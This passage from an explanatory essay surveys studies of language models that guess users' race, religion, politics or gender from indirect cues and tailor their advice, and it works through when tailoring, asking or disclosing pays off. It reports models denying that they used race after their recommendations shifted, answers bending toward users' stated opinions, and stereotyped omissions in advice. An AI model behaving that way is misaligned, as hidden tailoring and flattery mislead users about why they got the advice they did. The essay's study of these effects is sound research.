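| Black | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Hispanic | 35.2% | 38.3% | 49.0% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 11.9% | 18.5% |
| White | 39.2% | 39.3% | – |

Models mostly acknowledged using race when the user had stated it. When the cues were only implicit, they acknowledged it at most 7.7% of the time, even though their recommendations had shifted. A model's explanation is itself generated text and doesn't necessarily describe how the model produced its recommendations, so the denials shouldn't count as lies. But they do mean that users can't rely on discovering tailoring by asking about it.

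The shift doesn't prove that the models guessed anyone's race. A student who volunteers in Black communities may well want to hear about historically Black colleges, whatever their own background, and a model could make that connection without classifying the student. White users got much the same neighborhoods by default as when they revealed their race, but others had to reveal something to get recommendations closer to their own group. The study didn't ask any users whether they would want such recommendations.

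### Political views in ChatGPT's memory

A political party's supporters share beliefs, which makes them more like a moral community than a racial group is. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, without naming a party. They supplied the four opinions through either memory or custom instructions, a setting where users can write things for ChatGPT to consider in every chat. They then asked these four versions, and a fifth given no opinions, the same eight questions in new chats.

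When asked how to improve America, the version with Republican custom instructions suggested local school choice, a more secure border and term limits for Congress. The Democratic version proposed more funding for public schools, electoral reform and clean energy. All five versions described voter registration as necessary, but the Republican ones left out problems with the current system that the Democratic ones raised.

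The differences fit the two sets of opinions, but we can't tell from this design how much the opinions caused. The researchers asked most questions only once per version, and ChatGPT's choice of news stories varied from day to day even with the same account. They also measured vocabulary overlap, which is the number of words two answers shared divided by the number of distinct words across both. The two Republican versions had an average overlap of 0.23, slightly less than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic versions that used the same method, so by this measure there wasn't a recognizable "Republican answer". The Democratic versions resembled the one without opinions more closely (0.31 to 0.32) than the Republican versions did (0.25 to 0.26), so the default may have been closer to the Democratic side.

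ChatGPT didn't save any of the opinions to memory when the researchers simply repeated them up to ten times. Once an account had discussed abortion at length, ChatGPT saved support for diversity programs after a single message. It saved opposition to those programs only after 20 messages and then an explicit instruction to remember it. A user's memory file may therefore be an uneven record of what they think.

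### Turning the effect down inside a model

Behavioral tests can't show what happens between the cue and the answer. Yan, Wu and Le studied this in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), using five open models that are small by current standards (7 to 14 billion parameters). For each of nine identities, such as Black, female or adolescent, they used 50 pairs of conversations. In each pair, one conversation contained foods, hobbies or other cues associated with the identity, and the other had neutral details in the same places. Both ended with a request for five movies.

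A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Yan and colleagues found the layers through which the cues affected the answer and compared the activations at the end of the request:

s = ‖A(with cues) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

The numerator is the size of the difference the cues made, and the denominator puts it on a common scale. *s* tended to be larger when the cues changed the movie recommendations more, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Cues for a Black user or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues for a white user did so in none. When a conversation contained cues for two identities, the recommendations shifted 28–38% less than the sum of the two separate shifts.

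The researchers then tried to remove the effect in three of the models. They averaged the differences across conversations to get a direction *v* for an attribute such as race, and subtracted that direction from the activations *h* while the model was generating its answer:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

With α = 1, this removes the part of *h* that points along *v*, and higher values reverse its direction. In Qwen3-8B, α = 5 reduced the share of movies associated with the user's apparent race by about 13 percentage points in conversations that also contained age cues. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Telling the models to ignore demographics was often less effective, and with Mistral it sometimes made the shift larger.

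The models kept most of their general ability. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by at most 2.8 points at α = 5 and stayed within 0.6 points at α = 1. But MMLU doesn't test whether advice still suits the person who asked. Across 18 combinations of models and cues, the method significantly reduced the targeted content in seven, and left content related to the other cue unchanged in only three of those. A developer who suppressed guesses about age might also stop an assistant from choosing suitable movies for a child.

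Neplenbroek and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a related method. They could push a model's internal representation of the user toward an identity the user had stated. But when the user hadn't stated one, pushing the representation toward "no information" generally failed, and the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

A model could recommend Korean movies because the conversation was about Korean food, without inferring the user's identity. The Ramadan remark and the mortgage could also affect responses through their topics alone. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models first infer an identity and then act on it.

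### A guess that doesn't change the answer

A model can also form a guess and leave it out of the advice. In November 2026, a blogger tested this informally on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. One invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several messages, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question, and the blogger asked the model to estimate each user's current income only afterwards.

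Gemini estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, a tenfold difference. Its salary advice to them was about $147,500 and $145,000, respectively, a difference of about 2%. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT declined to give a figure but cited Aspen and boarding school as cues.

Other advice did change. The models were more likely to recommend romance when a request for a book began with "hii" and a smiling emoji, and science fiction or thrillers when the request was blunt. They described the user who wrote "hii" as probably a woman. They also gave more travel suggestions about safety and wellness to users who seemed feminine, and more about surfing and nightlife to users who seemed masculine.

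The blogger hypothesizes that later training left social stereotypes in the models but changed when they can affect an answer. A model's guess about a user's gender or class has little effect on answers about pay or medical care, where using it would look like discrimination, but it can still affect answers about books and holidays, where using it looks like personalization.

This is plausible, but the test can't establish it. An emoji makes a message more cheerful as well as more feminine, and a cheerful reader might want a lighter book. A salary question can be answered from the job market, so a wealthy background gave the model little reason to change its answer, whether or not training had taught it restraint. The income estimates came last, so the models may have formed them only when asked. Tonneau and colleagues' results also count somewhat against a clear boundary, since GPT-5.2's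 legal advice favored Black users with some cues and white users with others.

For anyone who wants to regulate or audit tailoring, it matters whether a model only guesses a user's community or also acts on the guess. A model can guess that a user is Muslim and still give the same mortgage advice, so an auditor can't conclude that the advice will change because a probe detects the guess, or rule out a guess because the advice is unchanged. The same guess might have no effect on an answer about interest rates but a large effect on one about marriage.

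### From salaries and movies to moral questions

Most of these experiments concern medical, legal or consumer advice, so they only suggest what might happen with moral questions. Some come closer to testing moral questions directly. Jin and colleagues included a question about whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, but their overall result combines it with questions about footballs and flags. Weeber and colleagues included 500 personal conflicts from Reddit, but their general findings also cover medical and political tasks. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's question about how to improve the world is at least partly moral. The version with Republican custom instructions recommended strong families, church programs and secure borders, while the version with Democratic instructions recommended education for girls, action on climate change and human rights.

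Prompt language has a more direct link to moral judgment. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies that gave language models versions of the Moral Machine, an experiment about whose lives a self-driving car should spare. The models' judgments matched human preferences well in some languages and poorly in others. Their judgments could vary this way without the models guessing anything about the user. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that such tests usually change both the language of the dilemma and the language the model reasons in together, so they can't show which one caused the difference.

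*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) applies something close to the causal test to moral dilemmas. It keeps each dilemma fixed and changes whether names or labels reveal the identities of the people in it. The results therefore concern whom a model favors, not whose morality it follows.

Elbadry and colleagues found that phrases such as "During Ramadan" moved models toward Islamic finance, which remains the closest evidence for the mortgage case. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) reports that religious cues can also add religious language to financial advice, especially advice about life insurance.

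It is unclear which side of the blogger's boundary moral questions would fall on. Whether to care for an aging parent at home is partly a matter of preference, but bad advice could do lasting harm. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models reason when a cultural norm conflicts with what an individual wants. The models tended to relax the norm when little was at stake or when the people involved wanted the same thing, and to keep it when the situation involved respect, hospitality, family obligation or ritual. The evidence comes from selected examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens. If the pattern holds more widely, a guess about community would have the most influence on the questions where a wrong guess is hardest to put right.

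## When a guess about community should change the answer

A model that has guessed a user's community can still give the answer it would give anyone else. Letting the guess change the answer is a form of *stereotyping*, treating a person as having a trait because people associate it with their group. Stereotyping can lead to mistakes, and some philosophers argue that it can wrong people even when it leads to none.

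### Two uncertain steps

Interest-free advice suits the user who mentioned Ramadan only if the user is Muslim and is also one of the Muslims who avoid paying interest. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the remark makes it 90% likely that the user is Muslim, that 60% of Muslims who would make such a remark avoid interest, and that nobody else does. The chance that the norm applies to this user is then:

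p = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

An assistant that is 90% sure of the user's religion would be right about the norm only slightly more often than a coin toss.

Better evidence about religion doesn't help much. If the user writes "I am a Muslim", the first figure rises to 1, but p rises only to 0.6. The second figure is also harder to estimate. A model learns about Muslims and mortgages from text, and people who write about the subject probably worry about interest more than people who simply take out a loan, so the model could easily overestimate it.

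The wording of the request is also evidence. Someone who avoids interest might well say so when asking about a mortgage. If half of such people would, the user's silence lowers p, the probability that they avoid interest, from 0.54 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.46), or about 0.37.

### The break-even point

Whether 0.54 is high enough depends on what the user gains from a correct guess and loses from a wrong one. Let conventional mortgage advice be the general answer, with a value of 0. If a tailored answer fits the user, it is better than the general one by an amount b. If it doesn't fit, it is worse by an amount c. The expected value of tailoring is pb − (1 − p)c, which is above zero when:

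p > c / (b + c)

Suppose b is 1 and c is 4. A user who avoids interest gains a little by not having to explain, while a user who doesn't might give up a perfectly good mortgage. Tailoring then pays only if p is above 0.8. At 0.54 its expected value is 0.54 − 1.84 = −1.30, so the general answer is better. Even a stated identity isn't enough here, because p can never exceed the share of members who hold the norm. (The earlier estimate that arguing a user's side raises approval only if the guess is right about 78% of the time comes from the same formula, with b = 0.06 and c = 0.21.)

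An observant Muslim could object to these values. If paying interest is a grave sin, advice that leads a believer into it is the worse mistake. With b at 4 and c at 1, the threshold falls to 0.2 and tailoring has an expected value of 1.70. One reply is that a believer who avoids interest will usually recognize it in an ordinary mortgage and ask for something else. A recent convert is less likely to recognize it, as is anyone considering a mixed investment fund that includes interest-bearing bonds. The formula doesn't determine which values of b and c are right, so whoever sets them is making a moral judgment.

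### What a question is worth

The assistant could also ask. Suppose the user answers honestly, and let q be the burden on the user in time and annoyance. Those who avoid interest then get the tailored answer and everyone else gets the general one, so asking is worth pb − q, or 0.54 − q in the original example. Asking is better than tailoring without asking if q is below 1.84, and better than both that and the general answer if q is below 0.54.

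More generally, the assistant should give the general answer if p is below q/b, tailor if p is above 1 − q/c, and ask in between. If q is high enough, there is no range in which it should ask. Lecture slides by Mutlu, a professor of interaction design, describe a similar scheme by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in which two threshold probabilities separate doing nothing, asking and acting.

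The table shows how the best choice changes with the stakes and the burden of asking. All the values are invented, and p is 0.54 throughout.

| Request | b | c | Tailoring beats the general answer above | Best choice if q = 0.3 | Best choice if q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, original values | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | Ask | General answer |
| Mortgage, an observant user's values | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | Ask | Tailor |
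| Dinner ideas | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Tailor | Tailor |

Higher stakes strengthen the case for asking the user. If b and c both become ten times larger, the threshold for tailoring stays the same, but a question can be ten times as inconvenient and still be worth asking.

The assistant also has to ask a question whose answer could change its response. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no information value if its answer would change neither the system's beliefs nor what it may do or does next. In the original example, "Are you Muslim?" is a bad question because the assistant would give the general answer either way. Even a "yes" raises p only to 0.6, which is still below 0.8. Asking "Do you want to avoid paying interest?" settles which answer to give and doesn't require the user to reveal a religion.

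*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes this kind of calculation. It simulates a user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much they would improve the result, and asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking. In one test, simulated users wanted meals cooked according to preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as non-dairy milk. The program satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when the researchers increased their reasoning effort. A developer who wants an assistant to ask about interest probably can't rely on it to do so on its own.

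The program also asked fewer questions when users could easily correct an answer afterwards, since a correction supplies the same information as a reply. But users can only correct what they notice, and they can notice a page about murabaha more easily than a little extra emphasis on the drawbacks of borrowing.

### Costs of personalization when the profile is accurate

The calculation assumes that a tailored answer helps whenever the guess is right. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a model has correct information about a user. They gave 13 models questions with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved past conversations, and with both. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, gender, health, emotional state and a stated preference, but not religion. The researchers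 used three measures, each scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores indicating larger side effects.

- *Irrelevant personalization.* Another model judged whether answers brought in personal details that the question didn't call for. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer, then compared it to crime statistics because of "your background".
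- *Useful-item recall.* The researchers collected the suggestions that models gave to many different users, had a model mark which would be useful to a particular user, and measured the share of these that the user's own answer contained.
- *Resistance to sycophancy.* A judge model compared each answer with a general one to see how far it had moved toward the user's opinion. One profile described a follower of pragmatism who found German idealism obscure. Asked to evaluate Hegel, GPT-5.4 answered from a pragmatist's point of view and said that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog".

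The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | No information | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalization | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Useful-item recall | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

People's ratings of the answers' usefulness hardly reflected these changes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose from 3.1 in the first condition to 3.6 in the last for the irrelevance questions, but fell from 4.6 to 4.3 for the advice questions and from 3.9 to 3.8 for the sycophancy questions. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings could therefore miss most of the effect.

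Some omissions followed stereotypes. When users asked about ways to earn extra income, the models steered women toward selling crafts and young people toward online surveys, and they left consulting out of answers to people in poor health. This analysis covers a single question, so it doesn't show how common such omissions are.

Useful-item recall is a harsh measure because it scores any answer that selects a few good options below one that lists everything. Someone who avoids interest loses nothing if the assistant leaves out fixed-rate loans. The sycophancy result is harder to dismiss. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers they tested switched to the opposite side, so the stated preference was driving the assessment.

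Past conversations caused much less irrelevant personalization than profiles did, probably because the system included them only when it decided a question needed them, but always included the profile. Asking a model to consider whether the personal information was necessary before answering had a similar benefit. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalization from 15.6 to 91.0, but raised its useful-item recall only from 30.6 to 38.9. A model can evidently stop mentioning a user's background much more easily than it can keep that background from narrowing its advice.

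For the mortgage, b may therefore be smaller than it looks. Even a user who does avoid interest could get an answer about murabaha that leaves out the ordinary advice on deposits, surveys and repair costs.

### Accurate guesses that wrong people

*Statistical Discrimination* (Lever, 2016) defines the practice as treating statistical inferences about people's groups as grounds for discriminating among them. One of Lever's examples is an employer who rejects women young enough to have children, expecting them to go on maternity leave. The employer may be right about the statistics, but many people would still say the women have a valid complaint.

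People often express the complaint by saying that the employer should treat each woman as an individual. If that meant never generalizing, it would rule out age limits for driving and most medical screening. Frederick Schauer has defended group generalizations in some areas of law and public policy, and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that statistical discrimination isn't objectionable in itself.

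The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson offers a narrower reading of the demand. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that it doesn't require anyone to give up generalizing. Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), develops the argument in three steps:

1. People are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they can shape their own lives.
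2. Respecting someone as autonomous requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices by which they have shaped their life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
3. It doesn't require ignoring other relevant information, including statistics about a group.

One of Eidelson's examples is an applicant rejected because of a criminal record despite clear evidence of rehabilitation. The record is relevant, but the decision doesn't account for what the applicant has done with his life since. Eidelson adds that predictions about people should allow for the possibility that they will choose differently in the future.

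On this account, an assistant may consider the Ramadan remark, but it would fail to respect the user if it kept recommending interest-free finance after the user had mentioned remortgaging twice. The account also treats "I'm fasting this week" differently from an Arabic name or a dialect, because fasting is usually a choice.

The "reasonably available" standard requires more of an assistant than of most of the people Eidelson discusses. An admissions officer with thousands of files can't interview every applicant about their values. An assistant is already talking with the user and can find out about their interest by asking one question, so it has less excuse for relying on the statistic.

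The philosopher Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can itself wrong someone. Basu, in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, begins with a philosopher at a conference dinner whom another guest takes for a waiter because of skin color. The guess fits the evidence, since most of the dark-skinned people in the room are staff, but the philosopher is still hurt afterwards. Basu then changes the case to remove the usual explanations:

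- The guest's belief was false. But a racist hermit who assumes from a photograph that Sanjeev smells of curry also wrongs him, even if Sanjeev has just cooked one.
- The guest acted on the belief. But the hermit never meets Sanjeev, who never learns what the hermit thinks.
- The hermit had poor evidence. But Sherlock Holmes reasons carefully and is nearly always right, and people still resent how he sizes them up.

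Her explanation is that all of them treat a person as an object to predict, when they should relate to them as someone with their own view. She thinks people owe more care to members of marginalized groups, who depend more on others for recognition. In *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (2018), she argues that an unjust world can supply good evidence for objectionable beliefs, so following the evidence isn't a complete defense.

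An objection based on the Holmes case may rule out too much, because good friends also predict each other, and a host who remembers that a guest doesn't drink is being thoughtful. Basu concedes that predicting people well can be a way of caring for them, and that people sometimes invite it. Her argument is also about what people owe one another in their relationships. It isn't clear that a language model has beliefs in the relevant sense, so the complaint may be better directed at a developer who chooses to have software make guesses about its users.

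If Basu is right, the calculation needs another term. Suppose that tailoring on a guess wrongs the user by an amount w, whether or not the guess is correct. Tailoring then pays only if:

p > (c + w) / (b + c)

If b is 1 and c is 4, a w of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. If w is as large as b, the threshold is 1 and no guess is accurate enough.

Users' reactions suggest that w is usually small but occasionally large. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had software draw conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chats. The participants rated 215 of these conclusions, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. They reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion, and accuracy didn't always prevent discomfort. Participants rated 22 conclusions as inaccurate and uncomfortable,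 and another 15 as accurate and uncomfortable. One of those 15 concerned legal records related to the participant's gender identity.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive conclusions that were surprising (average comfort 1.74) than with intrusive conclusions that were expected (3.17). The sample was small, and the participants knew a lot about AI and were looking at a list of conclusions in a study. They might have felt differently if they had discovered that one of those conclusions had been shaping ChatGPT's advice for months.

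### How ignoring background can fail people

Eidelson's account also counts against having an assistant disregard community altogether. In his example, a committee judges graduate school applicants partly by their relationships with faculty mentors. Faculty are more likely to respond to white men who seek a mentor, so the same record may represent more initiative from a Black woman, which a committee that ignores race will miss.

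In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models recognize relevant differences between groups. They wrote 16,000 questions across eight scenarios. Some concerned facts, such as the US draft, which applies only to men. Others concerned values, such as whether it is more harmful to call a Muslim a terrorist than to call a girl one. Tests on ten models showed that recognizing such differences is a separate skill from avoiding bias, and that methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing them.

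*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognize differences between groups but fall back on treating everyone equally because that is simpler. Its method has a model identify which group differences are relevant before making a decision, and this improved results on four benchmarks.

These findings support telling a Muslim user about interest-free finance more than they support assuming the user wants it. The draft law covers men whatever they think of it, so the second step in the probability calculation is certain, but whether a Muslim avoids interest depends on the person. The questions also appear to name the groups they compare, so a model doesn't have to guess anyone's identity. An assistant that knows interest matters to many Muslims has reason to raise the topic, but it still has to find out whether this user wants to avoid interest.

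### Five ways to respond

The assistant has more options than tailoring, asking and giving a general answer. The table compares five options using the original values (p = 0.54, b = 1, c = 4) and further invented assumptions. We assume that a question or a correction lowers the user's net benefit by 0.3. We also assume that naming interest-free finance as one option gives users who avoid interest 80% of the benefit of a tailored answer, while the extra reading time lowers every user's net benefit by 0.05.

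| Response | Further assumption | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Tailor silently | Nobody corrects a wrong guess | −1.30 |
| Tailor and disclose the guess | 90% of users correct a wrong guess | 0.23 |
| Offer several views | None | 0.38 |
| Ask | Users answer honestly | 0.24 |
| Wait for the user to say | Half of those who avoid interest say so | 0.19 |

The differences among the last four are too small to mean much, since slightly different assumptions would reorder them. Silent tailoring does much worse because it has no way to catch a mistake. It also tends to violate Eidelson's condition, because the user never gets a chance to supply the missing evidence.

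**Disclosure** could be as short as "Because you mentioned Ramadan, I've left out loans that charge interest. Tell me if that's wrong." Kantharuban and colleagues also called for disclosure in their study of race and recommendations. Disclosure works only if people read it and respond. In the example, its value falls below zero if fewer than about 76% of the users the AI guessed wrong about correct the guess. Naming the remark behind the guess may make the guess less surprising, which should help if Monteiro and colleagues' results carry over. But disclosure can do harm even when the guess is right. A sentence that begins "Since you seem to have left your religion" could be dangerous for someone who shares a computer with their family.

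**Offering several views** doesn't require a guess, so the assistant can do it for everyone, but a smaller share of readers then benefits. If 5% of all users are Muslim and 60% of those avoid interest, a sentence about interest-free finance helps only 3% of users, and it is worth including only if the burden on each reader is less than 0.024. The burden of one sentence might be that low. A paragraph for each religion and each ethical objection to banks would exceed that limit, so somebody still has to choose which views to include. Offering several views is also less helpful when the user wants a recommendation.

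**Asking** makes sense when a wrong guess would do serious harm and the right answer depends on one fact about the user. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, took roughly this position, telling the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. It suggested replacing trivial questions with a stated assumption that the user can correct. But a question can reveal the assistant's guess. If the assistant asks about paying interest only when a user seems Muslim, the user may work out why. Asking everyone who inquires about a mortgage avoids this, but most of them will find the question pointless.

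Waiting for users to mention their community is the least intrusive response, and it leaves them in control of what they reveal. But people can't request an alternative they have never heard of. A Muslim who believes every home loan charges interest may read the conventional advice, decide they can't buy a house, and leave without mentioning religion.

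## How a community label becomes a set of norms

A user who writes "I'm a Muslim and I want to avoid interest" has told the assistant their religion and their view of the norm. To help them buy a house, the assistant still has to know what avoiding interest involves: whether the bank must own the house before selling it to the customer, who pays for damage in the meantime, and what happens if an installment is late. The assistant can't get these rules from the word "Muslim" alone, so it needs another source for them.

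### Four sources of norms

| Source | What the assistant does | Whose version the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Answers from what it learned in training | That of the people who wrote most about the community |
| Persona instruction | Follows a direction such as "answer as a Muslim adviser would" | The same writers', narrowed to what the model treats as typical |
| Retrieval | Looks up passages in a chosen collection and answers from them | That of whoever chose the collection |
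| Single-faith system | Uses instructions, texts and sometimes training meant for one tradition | The builder's, and that of the scholars the builder trusts |

A general assistant mostly relies on recall, which favors whatever people write most often. Plum and colleagues give the example of a model that always answers "chopsticks" when asked which utensils Chinese people use, although they also use spoons and forks. The same problem arises with religious rulings, because thousands of websites may repeat one ruling while most scholars consider another stronger.

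A persona instruction can bring out what a model has already learned, though it adds no information itself. For *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, Graham and Noble (2026) evaluated 46 models on behalf of a French evangelical organization. Scores on ethical questions changed significantly when the prompt included "according to Christianity".

Retrieval lets the assistant show which council or scholar a rule comes from, but the model still has to apply the rule. Plum and colleagues describe a test in which models judged behavior in short stories set in 75 countries. Even with the relevant norm in the prompt, the best model, the small Mistral-7B, was right about 82% of the time, compared with about 95% for people. Current models would probably do better.

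### Four possible answers to a finance question

Elbadry and colleagues' *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* is the most detailed test of whether a model that picks the Islamic framework also gets the Islamic rule right. The correct Islamic answers come from an Arabic collection that experts had already checked. The topics follow the numbered standards of AAOIFI, a body that sets rules for Islamic banks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the correct Western answers from the text of financial regulations, and financial experts checked them.

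Sonnet also wrote two wrong answers to each question. These kept the citations, tone and length of the correct ones but contained two or three substantive errors. One example from Elbadry and colleagues requires a 30% deposit and makes the customer liable for damage before taking possession, but the standard it cites contains neither rule.

The researchers label the correct answers CI (Islamic) and CW (Western), and the incorrect ones II and IW. They call choosing II the *stereotype trap*, in which the model picks the framework the cue suggests but gets the rule wrong.

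The researchers asked twelve models the 304 questions in English and Arabic, with 50 openings. Two openings were neutral controls, and the rest included names, cities, jobs, religious remarks and combinations of these, some of them conflicting. They left out pairings that made no sense, such as a pension fund manager asking about a personal credit card.

Four formulas summarize the results, with P standing for the share of answers of each type:

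Islamic selection: p<sub>isl</sub> = P(CI) + P(II)

Error rate within Islamic answers: P(II) / (P(CI) + P(II))

Correct answers in either framework: K = P(CI) + P(CW)

Trap coefficient: τ = ΔK / Δp<sub>isl</sub>

Δ is the change from the version without a cue. If a cue makes Islamic answers more common, a negative τ means that correct answers became less common at the same time.

The 48 questions about shares, bonds and partnerships show how this works. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave these answers in English:

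| Opening | CI | CW | II | IW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 36 | 3 | 4 |
| "I want a Shariah-compliant option." | 13 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The model chose the Islamic framework in all 48 answers, up from 8. The error rate within those answers rose from 3 in 8 (38%) to 35 in 48 (73%), and the total number of correct answers in either framework fell from 41 to 13. The trap coefficient is (13 − 41) / (48 − 8) = −0.70, meaning that correct answers fell by seven for every ten answers that moved to the Islamic framework.

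The coefficient counts a correct Western answer as a success, though such an answer is of little use to someone who asked for a Shariah-compliant option. Correct answers relevant to that user actually rose from 5 to 13, but wrong answers that looked Islamic rose from 3 to 35, and the user would have trouble telling the two kinds apart.

### A large gap between models

The table shows the English results for all 304 questions.

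| Model | Islamic answers, no cue | Islamic answers after the Shariah request | Share of the latter that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 99% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 99% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 97% | 66% |
| Four smaller open models | 3–13% | 63–91% | 69–79% |
| Three models built for Arabic | 13–18% | 74–90% | 57–70% |

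The study's main result is that two large open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B, chose the Islamic framework 97% of the time when explicitly asked for a Shariah-compliant option, and that 57–66% of those choices were wrong. That request is an instruction rather than a cue about identity, but errors were about as common after an identity cue. Across the nine models outside the frontier group, 67% of Islamic answers were wrong after the request and 68% were wrong after "I am a Muslim".

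A simpler test would have offered one Islamic and one Western answer, both correct, and counted how often the model chose the Islamic one. Qwen would have scored 97% and seemed to adapt almost perfectly to the user. With four options, only about a third of its answers were both Islamic and correct. The two-choice test can't show this because it includes no wrong answers.

A model that recognized Islamic vocabulary and then guessed would be wrong half the time. Qwen and Gemma were wrong more often, probably because the wrong answers were written so that a model relying on vocabulary would choose them. Error rates might therefore be lower when a model writes its own advice.

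On 64 control questions that had no distinct Islamic answer, the two larger open models were right 85% of the time, so the open models weren't simply bad at finance. On 41 questions about purely Islamic subjects, such as charitable endowments, 58% of their Islamic answers were wrong. Training for Arabic didn't solve the problem except on gold trading, where the Shariah request lowered the error rate of all three Arabic-centered models when the questions were in Arabic. Elbadry and colleagues point out that the AAOIFI standard on gold is the most codified rule in their collection.

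The evidence that the cues made the models worse at Islamic finance is weaker. Without a cue, Gemma gave an Islamic answer to only about 12 of the 304 questions, and four of those answers were wrong. With a cue, its error rate rose from 33% to 57%, but the first rate is based on about 12 answers and the second on more than 290. Gemma may have chosen the Islamic framework mainly when it had the right rule, in which case the request exposed an existing gap in its knowledge. Elbadry and colleagues propose a similar explanation and say they haven't tested it directly.

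The researchers converted the activations at each layer of the eight open models into probabilities for the four answers. In six models, the correct Islamic answer was more probable than the incorrect one in earlier layers but not in later ones. In the two Gemma 3 models, it was never more probable. Some models may therefore contain the right rule and still give the wrong one, though the researchers treat these readings as descriptive and not as proof of a cause.

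The test presented each question's answers in only one order, which could have distorted the results because some models favored certain positions. In Arabic, Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct Islamic answer 53% of the time when it was option B and almost never otherwise. Sonnet also wrote three of the four answers, which might have helped Anthropic's models. But Google's Gemini had the lowest error rate, and the pattern held for 50 questions that GPT-4o rewrote. The open models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

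The earlier calculation of when tailoring is worthwhile didn't account for these errors. If r is the chance that a tailored answer states the norm correctly, the chance that the answer suits the user falls from p to p × r. With p at 0.54, Opus's accuracy of about 93% gives 0.50, and Qwen's accuracy of about 34% gives 0.18. Qwen's result is below even the threshold of 0.2 for an observant user who has much to gain from a tailored answer.

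### Which cues moved the models

The next table shows how much some of the openings raised or lowered the share of Islamic answers, in percentage points, averaged over the twelve models in English.

| Opening | Change |
|---|---|
| "I want a Shariah-compliant option" | +66 |
| The user works at an Islamic bank | +62 |
| "I am a Muslim" | +49 |
| The user works at an Islamic charity or a mosque | +32 |
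| The user has just paid zakat, the obligatory alms | +30 |
| The user mentions Ramadan, iftar or the hajj | +27 |
| The user lives in a Gulf city such as Riyadh | +24 |
| A man's name such as Abdulrahman | +13 |
| A man's name such as Muhammad | +11 |
| A Christian Arab man's name such as Boutros | +5 |
| "I am a Christian" | +5 |
| "I follow no religion" | −11 |

Religious practices had more than half the effect of an outright declaration, while names had much less. Openings that contained the word "Islamic" had some of the largest effects, but openings about an inheritance, which Islamic law regulates in great detail, tended to move the answers slightly toward the Western framework. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that models respond more to identity words than to situations in which Islamic rules matter.

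The average effect of "I am a Christian" was small because it moved the models in opposite directions. It made the three frontier models about 14 points less likely to choose an Islamic answer, but made Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B about 22 points more likely. Perhaps any mention of religion led these two models to treat the question as one about religious finance, and Islamic finance was the most common kind in their training data. A Christian user would then get another religion's rules, and those rules would probably be wrong.

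Even without a cue, switching to Arabic raised Sonnet's share of Islamic answers from 28% to 82%. The ranking of the cues stayed nearly the same.

### Identity labels and unrelated abilities

A label can also affect answers unrelated to a community's norms. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested 31 stated identities, covering religion, race, gender, age, politics, disability and sexuality. The system instructions included "You are a helpful assistant. I am", followed by the identity.

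The researchers chose this wording because others led models to take on the user's identity. One model, given that the user was a senior citizen, began its answer to a math problem with "Let's see, my dear." If a developer stores "the user is Muslim" in memory, the assistant could likewise answer as if it were Muslim.

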